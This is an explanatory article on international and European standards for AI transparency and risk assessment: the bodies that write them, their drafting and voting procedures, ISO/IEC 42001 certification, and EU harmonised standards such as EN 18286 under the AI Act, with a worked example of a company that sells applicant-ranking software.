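# Standards for AI transparency and risk assessment, and the bodies that write them

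## What an AI standard is, who writes it and how it gains force

A technical standard is a document, agreed under the rules of a recognised body, that sets requirements or guidance for repeated use. Standards for artificial intelligence are newer than those for screw threads and shipping containers. They set out how a company should document an AI system and look for the harm it might do, and how somebody else could check that work. Following them is voluntary in nearly every case, though a company that sells to governments or into the European Union may have little real choice.

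The number of published AI standards has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed six from its main AI committee. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 and was preparing another 48, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal on standards. The corresponding European committee had published 18 and was preparing 35. The data sheet's counts include technical reports, which contain no requirements, so the number of standards in the strict sense is lower.

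### Laws, standards, frameworks and codes

A law binds everyone it covers, and regulators and courts enforce it. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for instance, covers high-risk systems such as tools that rank job applicants. It requires the provider, the company that places the system on the market, to manage the system's risks, keep logs and inform the organisations that use it. The Act gives little technical detail on how to do this. Standards supply that detail, including how to run the risk process, which events to log and what the instructions should contain. A standard gets its authority from the procedure used to write it, in which members of the standards body comment, vote and can appeal.

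A voluntary framework follows no such procedure. One organisation, usually a government agency, writes the text, takes public comments as it sees fit and publishes the result under its own name. The best-known AI example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is not a standard in the strict sense.

Regulators are more directly involved in codes of practice than in standards. The authority that oversees a law brings companies and outside experts together to write down how the companies can meet their duties. The European Commission has endorsed such a code for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and organised the drafting of another on transparent AI systems. It regards these codes as similar in purpose to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at its request to support an EU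 law. But only a harmonised standard can bring a presumption of conformity, meaning that a company that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers.

### Four kinds of standard

Standards also differ in what they are about, and a reader who mistakes one kind for another will expect the wrong things from it.

Terminology standards define terms and categories. ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic AI concepts, and ISO/IEC 12792 provides a taxonomy of the information people might want about an AI system. Complying with a glossary means little by itself, but drafters of other standards borrow its definitions, so a vague definition weakens those standards too. In April 2023 the committee backed a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free to read. This is unusual because ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards and national bodies normally sell the texts.

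A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for what, which policies exist, and how managers review and correct the results. The AI version is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A certified company has satisfied an auditor about its procedures, but the certificate is not evidence that any particular chatbot it makes gives correct answers.

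Process standards describe how to carry out one piece of work, such as managing risk (ISO/IEC 23894) or handling data from collection to deletion (ISO/IEC 8183). They overlap with management system standards, because a management system consists of processes, but management system standards generally address the whole organisation rather than a single job within it.

Test-method and performance standards deal with the AI system itself. A test method specifies how to measure a property, and a performance standard adds the value the product must reach. This group includes the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks and a draft, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring how well systems classify and recommend. The titles Portail Qualité lists in this area use the terms "assessment", "evaluation methods" and "performance measurement", and none includes a required value. Titles are weak evidence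 about contents, but these suggest that the committees have spent more effort on how to measure systems than on what results to require.

### What "transparency" and "risk assessment" cover

In a standard, transparency covers information about a system and how that information reaches the people who need it. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, wants instructions and an honest account of the system's limits. An auditor wants technical documentation and logs, and a person refused a loan by the system may want an explanation. The committees have divided the subject roughly according to these needs. Besides the taxonomy, the international committee has a specification on explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254) and a draft on logging (ISO/IEC 24970). The European draft prEN 18229 has three parts, covering logging, transparency and human oversight.

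Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how severe it would be, and comparing the estimate with criteria set in advance. It is part of risk management, which also includes measures to reduce risk and the decision whether to accept the risk that remains (the residual risk). The European draft standard on risk management is prEN 18228. Both committees also treat impact assessment as a separate topic, which focuses on the people a system affects rather than the organisation that runs it.

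### The bodies and their voters

| Body | What it is | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Two global organisations of national members; IEC specialises in electrical engineering. Their joint subcommittee SC 42 writes the international AI standards. | National standards bodies, one vote per country |
| CEN and CENELEC | Their European counterparts. The joint committee JTC 21 writes the European AI standards. | National members, with weighted votes on standards |
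| ETSI | The European body for telecommunications and related digital technology | Companies and other members take part directly; national bodies vote on full European Standards |
| ITU | The United Nations agency for telecommunications | Member governments have the final say; companies and universities take part as sector members |
| IEEE | A worldwide professional association of engineers | Individuals or companies that join the ballot group for a project |
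| National standards bodies | ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and so on | Committees of domestic experts settle the national position |
| Government agencies such as NIST | Publishers of frameworks, guidance and measurement methods | Nobody; the agency decides |

The European Union (2012), in its regulation on standardisation, names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the three organisations that adopt European standards.

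SC 42 dates from 2017 and first met in April 2018. Each country chooses whether to join as a participating member (P-member), which must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member (O-member), which receives the documents and may comment. In December 2020 SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observing members. ISO also lists several dozen liaisons with other committees and outside organisations, including the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. The larger liaison organisations can propose projects and send experts but cannot vote.

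JTC 21 followed in June 2021. Its participants come from more than 20 countries and include businesses of all sizes, researchers, consumers and campaigning organisations, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat. Individual experts apply through their national standards body. In Luxembourg, for example, 28 delegates sit on a national AI commission that follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC remind their partner organisations that cooperation at European level does not replace national participation, because members form opinions and decide votes in the national bodies.

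### One draft from proposal to publication

The transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, is a fair example of the international route. SC 42 agreed in October 2021 to put the project to a ballot, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The rules below come from the latest Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the first edition that the two organisations fully share. SC 42 drafted the taxonomy under earlier editions, which had much the same stages.

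A project begins with a proposal, ideally with a first draft attached. P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of the approving countries must also name experts to do the work. The requirement to name experts keeps out projects that have support but no one to write them.

A working group then produces the working draft. Its national experts act in a personal capacity, so a German engineer does not speak for Germany there. National positions come in with the committee draft, on which national bodies send written comments over eight to 16 weeks. The committee has to respond to every comment. Usually nobody votes at this point. The chair judges whether the members have reached consensus, and if they have not, a revised committee draft goes round. (The chair can also skip the committee stage where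 the experts already agree.)

The public enquiry comes next. Every national body of ISO and IEC, including those that take no part in the committee, now has 12 weeks to vote. ISO expects members to show the draft to as wide a range of people in their own countries as possible. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

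When only P-members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the votes to pass, because the limit on negative votes is stricter than the two-thirds condition. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and nine against. The 70 per cent in favour meets the two-thirds condition, but the draft fails because 30 per cent are against. If six countries that are not P-members also vote yes, the nine negative votes are exactly a quarter of the 36 cast, and the draft passes.

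A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the revised text becomes a final draft and goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Nobody may change its substance at that stage, and further comments are held for the next revision. ISO and IEC publish an approved text within six weeks.

The three ballots and the comment round add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths. The taxonomy came out in 2025, more than three years after SC 42 agreed to ballot it, so most of the time must have gone into writing and working through comments. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, and the standard came out in 2023. ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

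### What "consensus" means

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must seek to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN uses the same definition. Consensus need not be unanimity, which *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a CEN guidance page for members, defines as the absence of negative votes.

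Much depends on how "important part" is interpreted. At ISO and IEC, the committee's leadership decides, case by case, whose interests are concerned and whether an objection is sustained. If it is, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but may go ahead if the attempt fails. The Directives state explicitly that sustained opposition is not a veto, though an objector can appeal. The chair, who has no vote, therefore holds considerable power during drafting. That power shrinks once the enquiry starts, because the national ballots follow numerical thresholds and the sustained opposition test no longer applies.

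Before a national vote, CEN asks each member to weigh the views of industry, authorities and civil society in its country, and to abstain if they cannot agree. A trade union or software company whose view does not prevail nationally has no separate vote at CEN.

### The European route

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a European project starts with a check on whether an existing or planned international standard would suffice. Agreements with ISO and IEC allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt an international text or run the approvals in parallel. For the AI Act, the Commission prompts the work with a standardisation request that identifies the legal requirements the standards should cover. At least five countries must commit to taking part in a project. From then on, members observe a "standstill", which bars them from publishing a national standard that would conflict with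 the European one.

Much as in the international procedure, experts draft the text in a working group and a chair looks for consensus. If doubt persists, a majority of the committee's members can decide. The public enquiry lasts 12 weeks and combines comments with a vote. An eight-week Formal Vote on the final text follows, but the text may go directly to publication if the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC have shortened parts of this route for the AI Act.

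The thresholds depend on which of the two organisations leads the project. At CEN, 55 per cent of the votes cast must be in favour, and the approving countries must hold at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries that voted. A group of countries with more than 35 per cent of that population can therefore block a draft. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71 per cent of the votes when weighted on a fixed scale.

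CEN's *Voting policy* requires votes on anything the Commission has requested to be counted twice, once for all members and once for only those from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the EEA members approve a standard, it passes even if the full membership has rejected it. If the full membership approves it but the EEA members do not, the technical board looks for agreement, and if it finds none, the EEA members decide. The British member, for example, can vote on an AI Act standard but cannot help pass one that the EEA members oppose.

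In Europe, members of CEN and CENELEC must normally adopt an approved European Standard as an identical national standard within about six months and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Members of ISO and IEC may adopt an international standard but do not have to.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A national standards body's duty to adopt a standard does not oblige any company to follow it. The most direct way to put pressure on companies is to cite the standard in law. A legislator can make the standard compulsory or, as in the EU, leave it optional and attach a legal advantage to following it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives international standards a special status, so governments have a reason to start from them when drafting their own technical rules.

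Buyers can get a similar result without legislation. A ministry buying an AI system can require a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 in its tender, which excludes bidders without one. A private customer can write the standard into a contract, so that ignoring it becomes a breach. Liability law gives standards a looser kind of force. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may well look to a published standard for what careful companies do. Departing from the standard does not automatically prove negligence, and following it is not a complete defence, but lawyers will cite it. Suppliers also face market pressure when competitors hold a certificate and customers begin to ask why they do not.

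### Who checks, and who checks the checker

All these routes raise the question of how to prove that a standard has been met. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, can compare its own work with the standard and declare the result, which is called self-assessment. This is quick and cheap, but its reliability depends on the company's candour and skill. A large customer, such as a bank, can send its own staff to examine the supplier. The bank has good reason to be thorough, but the next customer will have to repeat the examination, and a small one may lack the expertise or leverage to do it.

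The company can instead pay an independent certification body to audit it and state in writing that it meets the requirements. ISO and IEC write standards and leave certification to others. One audit can serve many customers if they trust the auditor. To support that trust, a separate organisation, usually a national accreditation body, can accredit a certifier or laboratory, which means formally recognising that it is competent.

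Accreditation bodies assess certifiers of AI management systems against the criteria in ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in 2025, two years after the management system standard itself. Certifiers who started earlier had to use general rules for auditing any kind of management system. In July 2026, standards for checking AI systems, rather than the organisations that make them, were less advanced. Portail Qualité still listed both SC 42's guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes (ISO/IEC 42007) and JTC 21's conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285) as drafts.

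## The case for one set of international standards agreed by consensus

Companies can already pay for an independent audit against one international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and show the certificate to customers in any country. Standards bodies, certifiers and multinational suppliers would like more of AI governance to work this way. Every country would start from the same texts and add its own rules only where its law requires more.

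### What a common text saves

Take again the company that sells software for ranking job applicants. If it sells in Germany, Canada and Japan, and each country has its own rules on documentation and risk, the company must describe the same product three times, in three vocabularies, and pay for three audits. None of this improves the software. With a common text, most of it becomes one job. Customers save too. If 20 suppliers each sell to the same 50 banks and every bank examines every supplier, the banks carry out 1,000 examinations, whereas 20 audits would do if they all accepted the certificate. (They may not. A bank that accepts the certificate and still sends its own questionnaire has saved very little.)

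Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, make the efficiency argument even for Europe, where the law is unusually demanding. Many of the process duties that European standards must cover already appear in international texts on management systems, risk and quality. They recommend that European drafters import those clauses where possible instead of rewriting them. Global companies would then face fewer conflicts, and firms that sell compliance tools could reach the market sooner. Where a duty in EU law has no international counterpart, they say European standards must spell it out precisely.

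The World Trade Organization's agreement also favours international standards. A government that writes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. A regulation that follows the standard for a recognised purpose, such as safety, is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that departs from the standard must be ready to justify its choice. Exporters value these rules because a national regulation can shut out foreign products without mentioning them, by requiring a test that only domestic laboratories perform.

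Supporters also like that a new edition needs only the votes of national standards bodies, whereas amending a statute requires a legislature. ISO and IEC review each international standard at least every five years, so the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is due for review by the end of 2028. References between standards complicate revision, however. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary specifically from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, so a better definition in a later edition of that glossary won't apply to ISO/IEC 42001 until the committee updates ISO/IEC 42001 too.

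In public, supporters of this position talk more about trust than about trade. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* calls ISO/IEC 42001 "an essential tool for businesses". Linda Moon, who directs global quality and accreditation at BSI, the British standards body, speaks of "credible, internationally recognised AI management system certification". KPMG (2026) obtained a certificate for its Canadian firm, and Kareem Sadek, a partner there, said that boards and regulators increasingly ask "how AI is being governed, who is accountable". Their argument may be right, but their enthusiasm is not evidence for it, because they all have something to sell. ISO's members sell the texts, BSI also sells audits, and Sadek expects the experience to help KPMG advise clients.

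IFAN, an international federation of standards users, surveyed 861 users in 2025. They adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, and regulation and suppliers' requirements drove much of their daily use, according to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*. The survey covered standards in general, and most respondents were small firms or European organisations.

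### How the documents fit together

| Standard | Subject | What an organisation can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Terms and concepts | Use the definitions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI | Meet the requirements and obtain a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Managing AI risk | Follow the guidance; no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Assessing a system's impact on people and society | Follow the guidance; no certificate |

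ISO/IEC 42001 is the central standard in the family. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42005 adds a method for assessing how an individual AI system affects people. The other standards help an organisation do what ISO/IEC 42001 requires but does not describe in detail.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause numbers, headings and core wording as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, which makes a company's second certificate easier to get than its first. The logistics company TVS SCS UK, for instance, already had formal systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment when it introduced an AI assistant. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the company began by mapping the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 onto those systems. It could build on its existing data management, cybersecurity and risk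 processes. It also set up metrics for the assistant itself, such as the number of messages.

All these standards follow a cycle that managers call plan-do-check-act. In ISO/IEC 42001, planning takes up roughly clauses 4 to 7, in which the organisation works out its circumstances, writes a policy, assesses risks and provides staff and money. In clause 8 it carries out its plans and repeats the risk assessments. In clause 9 it checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management. In clause 10 it corrects any failures and removes their causes. Certificates typically last three years, with an external surveillance audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

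ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing risk but does not require them to use it. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general guideline that can be applied to risks as different as currency swings and fires. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets the context and criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks. It consults the people concerned, monitors and keeps records throughout. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps this process and adds advice where AI differs from other sources of risk. One annex lists objectives that an AI system can put at risk, including fairness, privacy and robustness. Another lists typical sources of risk, such as opaque models, a high level of automation and problems with training data. A third matches the steps of risk management to the stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. This is useful because a model that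 is retrained, or that keeps learning in use, may differ from the one whose risks the organisation assessed.

### One company, from policy to impact assessment

Suppose the company with the applicant-ranking software seeks a certificate. The details below are invented, but the steps follow ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023).

The company first decides what its management system will cover. It may include the ranking software and leave out the chatbot on its website, as long as it documents the choice. It also determines its role, which in this case is provider. The employers who buy the software are its customers, and the applicants are the "AI subjects".

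Top management then writes an AI policy. The policy must suit the company's purpose, provide a basis for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system. It can be short. This company's policy might state that a person reads every application before anyone rejects it.

The company next sets risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It might require every group of applicants to reach the shortlist at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group, a rule of thumb from American employment practice. ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria but specifies no numbers, so the company chooses the figure itself.

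With criteria in place, the company can assess its risks under clause 6.1.2. It identifies what could help or hinder its AI objectives. For each risk, it estimates the consequences for the company, individuals and society and, where possible, a realistic likelihood. It then compares the resulting risk level with the criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. The method must produce consistent and comparable results when assessments are repeated.

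The company knows much less about what happens to a rejected applicant than about its own exposure to lawsuits and lost customers. Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate impact assessment to examine such effects. It covers the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse in the society and jurisdiction where people will use it. The company must consider the results in its risk assessment.

The company then turns to ISO/IEC 42005. The law firm CMS sets out the recommended steps in its *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. The company first decides which of its systems need a full assessment, as a hiring tool plainly does. It defines what the assessment covers and who is responsible for each part. It also sets thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses and decides who must approve them. Lawyers, engineers and people from the business then analyse the benefits and harms, consulting the people the system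 affects and estimating the size and likelihood of each effect. A named person approves the result. The company repeats the assessment when the system's use, users, data or legal setting changes. If it already has a privacy impact assessment, it can reuse the parts that overlap.

ISO/IEC 42005 includes an example template. Filled in for the ranking software, its main parts might contain the following:

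| Part of the template | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System information | Software that ranks job applications for medium-sized employers |
| Intended and unintended uses | Intended: to put applications in order for a recruiter. Unintended: to reject everyone below a certain score |
| Data and its quality | Past hiring decisions from client companies; few applicants over 55 |
| Algorithm and model | A language model that the company trained further on those decisions |
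| Deployment environment | Personnel departments in Germany and Canada; recruiters with half a day's training |
| Interested parties | Applicants, recruiters, works councils, regulators |
| Benefits and harms | Faster replies for applicants; lower rankings for people with career breaks |

The entry about career breaks goes back into the risk assessment. If the risk exceeds the company's criteria, clause 6.1.3 on risk treatment requires the company to choose a response and work out the necessary controls, meaning any measures that change the risk. The company might retrain the model without employment dates and remove the option to reject applicants by score.

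The company then compares its controls with the reference list in Annex A to see whether it has missed anything. That list has 38 controls under nine headings, including policies, data, the system's life cycle, information for users and relations with suppliers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. The company need not use every control on the list, and it may need to add its own because the list is not complete.

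The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. A company that builds everything itself might exclude the control on suppliers. An auditor can then check the company against its statement. A designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk. The team then adds the new measures and the remaining harms to the impact assessment, which is complete until something changes.

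### Uptake so far

Few organisations were certified to ISO/IEC 42001 as of April 2026, according to BSI (2026), which announced that month that Sekuro, a cybersecurity consultancy, was the first company of its kind in Australia to hold a certificate. By comparison, a fifth of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the Estonian standards body EVS.

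The ISO Survey, the worldwide count of certificates, has only just begun to include ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 management system standards, but not this one. It first appears in the next edition, which Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced in October 2026. Global ACI, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million of them are for the standards on quality (1,611,729), environmental management (739,390) and workplace safety (599,532), which leaves some 330,000 for all the others, including ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001, the most similar standard, had 96,709 certificates a year earlier, nearly two decades after its first edition.

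According to GlobalSTD, ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76 per cent between 2023 and 2024. For such an old standard, the rise more likely reflects a change in who reported than a sudden surge in certification, so comparisons between years need care.

The certificate holders are at least varied. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained accredited certification in November 2024 for four services, including one that transcribes speech. Bahrain's Council of Representatives became the first legislature with a certificate, according to the certifier SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). The Saudi national standards body followed in March. An American company and two Gulf institutions work under very different laws, yet all three were certified against the same text, as supporters of international standards would hope.

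National adoptions also support the case for a single set of international standards. Britain publishes the standard as BS ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI has adopted ISO/IEC 42005 as its companion. Slovenia's standards institute issued an identical national version in November 2025. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) mentions an Australian version too. Adoption is optional, so each national body chose to adopt the text, but this does not show that companies in the country use it.

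A single certificate may not be enough in every market, even when the standard is the same. In January 2026, the British accreditation service accredited BSI to certify AI management systems, the think tank CEPA reports. BSI also holds accreditations from American and Dutch bodies for the same standard. A certifier would have little reason to hold three accreditations if one were enough everywhere.

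### The sound system with a faulty product

The applicant-ranking company could carefully do everything described above and still sell software that ranks older engineers too low, because nobody thought to test for that. Its certificate would remain valid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the objection in legal terms: a certificate "does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair". ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, also includes this caveat.

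The gap follows from how the standard works. If the company had set its shortlisting criterion at 60 per cent instead of 80, it could have followed the same steps and received the same certificate, unless a law required more. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has no classification of technical failures and no way to score how exposed a given system is. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. That reflects well on how AWS manages the four services, but a customer cannot learn from it how often the transcription service transcribes a word incorrectly.

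Other methods assess the product itself. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has an assessment catalogue, much like a long questionnaire, that an assessor uses to examine one AI system step by step and collect evidence about its technical properties. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this approach with ISO/IEC 42001, which focuses on the organisation.

Defenders of the standard largely concede the facts and argue that a general standard could not do better. ISO claims only, in the standard's introduction, that a conforming organisation can produce evidence of its responsibility and accountability. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a single pass mark for all AI systems would make no sense, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. They propose that general standards set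 out the process and the kinds of evidence, and that sector standards add the thresholds.

Process also matters because companies often update their models, and the data those models handle changes too. A test at launch is therefore weak evidence about the version customers use a year later. A management system makes someone responsible for testing again and acting on the results. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* applies this to red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests belong under clause 8, the results under clause 9 and the repairs under clause 10, so the testing continues after the person who started it leaves.

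This is a convincing defence of the standard, but a weaker one of the certificate as companies advertise it. Until sector standards set the thresholds, each company applies its own criteria, and buyers may never see them, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to make the necessary controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate".

There is little evidence on results, though it could settle part of the argument. *CORTEX* cites studies from logistics and clinical settings that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust, which mostly benefit the organisation. Comparing errors or complaints at companies with and without a certificate would better show the effects on people affected by their AI systems. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin and notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, so it may be too early for such a comparison.

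The objection also has legal consequences in the European Union. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company with a management system under ISO/IEC 42001 will have done much of the work the AI Act requires, but it gets no presumption of conformity. The European Commission has found that the standard does not fit the Act.

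## The case for standards commissioned by the regulator and tied to law

The European Commission ordered a new quality management standard from CEN and CENELEC rather than rely on ISO/IEC 42001. In October 2026 that standard, EN 18286, became the first cited in the EU's Official Journal in support of the AI Act. The EU has made product law this way since the late 1980s, beginning with toys and machinery. Legislators decide what a product must achieve, engineers write how to achieve it, and the Commission checks the engineers' text before it gains legal effect.

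### Why the EU orders standards

Laws of this type contain "essential requirements". CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public-comment draft of the quality management standard, defines these as results to attain or hazards to deal with, without specifying a technical solution. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements apply to the product, while Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system.

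The wording is general. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but the applicant-ranking company cannot tell from it how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. The legislators could have put such details into the Act, but they would then have had to debate log formats and amend the law whenever engineers found a better one. If they had left the details to companies, 27 national authorities might each have interpreted "appropriate" differently.

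Commissioned standards are supposed to avoid both problems. They also give companies less freedom to set their own aims than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because a harmonised standard has to serve the Act's objectives rather than the company's.

Standards tied to law give companies a clearer idea of when they have done enough to comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promises them legal certainty and "usable engineering practice" from EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to the standard from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection.

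The European Union's decision to delay parts of the AI Act is better evidence that companies depend on standards. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble lists the delayed standards as one reason why compliance was more burdensome than expected. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, to August 2028. Supporters of the European approach can cite this as proof of demand for standards, while sceptics can object that the EU had to postpone its own law because a committee had not finished its work.

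### From request to presumption

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so the drafters started from a proposal that was still changing. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, replaced that request with one that follows the final Act. The new request kept the same ten subjects and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision. It expires on 28 February 2027.

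CEN and CENELEC may decline a request, but if they accept it, they must meet conditions that do not apply to an ISO committee. Their definitions must not contradict those in the Act, and they may build on ISO or IEC texts only if those texts are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. They must bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection, consider the costs for small companies, and report to the Commission every three months. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The standards must also reflect the state of the art, by which the Commission means accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research.

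JTC 21 then drafts the text under the European procedure, in which national members comment and vote. The Commission wants public authorities to take part throughout, so that they raise any objections before the engineers have finished.

Next, the Commission assesses whether the text satisfies the request and the law. It has a contractor for this work, and *Annex Z* (Mlanao, 2025), from a training session for CEN-CENELEC's partner organisations, covers the contractor's role. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission decided to assess drafts of the AI standards before the public enquiry. JTC 21 finalised its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry opened in May 2026.

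If the final assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. The journal prints the reference and not the text. (The German standards body sells its edition of the draft on risk management from €173.40, although the EU's Court of Justice recognised in 2024 an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.)

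Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Suppose an authority doubts that the ranking software keeps adequate logs. If the company followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to show that the logs still fall short of the Act. Without such a standard, the company has to argue from the Act's general wording that its logs are adequate. The presumption does not protect a company whose product turns out to break the law.

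For some companies, following cited standards also affects who checks the product. The Act lets providers of biometric systems assess their own conformity if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. Providers of hiring software assess their own conformity whether or not they apply the standards.

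Companies may still choose another solution, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* page, but then they have to prove that it meets the law. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so start-ups probably have less choice about following the standards than it appears.

### EN 18286 and the meaning of quality

EN 18286 has gone through the whole procedure. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the final vote closed on 11 June. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 14 October.

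In ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations, whereas in the enquiry draft of EN 18286 it means compliance with the law, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the draft's definition, software that ranks job applicants is of poor quality if it discriminates, even if recruiters are happy with it.

The applicant-ranking company would begin by identifying the legal requirements that apply to its software and deciding which systems its quality management system covers. It would then write a strategy for regulatory compliance, which must address each essential requirement. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a seller's page that reproduces part of the draft, lists the options. The company can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission writes), other standards, its own solution or a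 combination of these. As an example of an in-house solution, the draft describes a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that develops its own technical approach from an in-depth risk assessment.

The other clauses cover the product from conception to retirement. Top management adopts a quality policy and assigns responsibilities. The company controls design, testing, data and product documentation. It also has to manage its suppliers, which is important if the software runs on another company's language model. After launch, it monitors the software's performance, reports serious incidents and corrects problems. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their rights.

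The company also needs a procedure for handling changes. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the company said from the start that it would retrain the model every quarter within certain limits, it can keep doing so. If it starts selling the software to banks to rank loan applicants, the purpose has changed, and the Act requires a new conformity assessment.

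Much of this will be familiar to a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The draft matches its clauses to that standard in one annex and to ISO 9001 in another, so the company can see which procedures it can keep.

### What Annex ZA covers

A harmonised standard may not cover every legal requirement on its subject. Its Annex Z, called Annex ZA in the AI standards, shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. Under the Commission's request, a standard must distinguish the clauses needed for legal compliance from the rest. Annex Z must list any relevant requirements that the standard covers only in part or leaves out. If a definition differs from the Act's, the annex must note the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering the requirement that the other standard addresses.

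Both drafts label Annex ZA "informative", the usual term for parts of a standard that contain no requirements. But CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that a provider who complies with the mandatory clauses, those with the word "shall", gets a presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements mapped in that annex.

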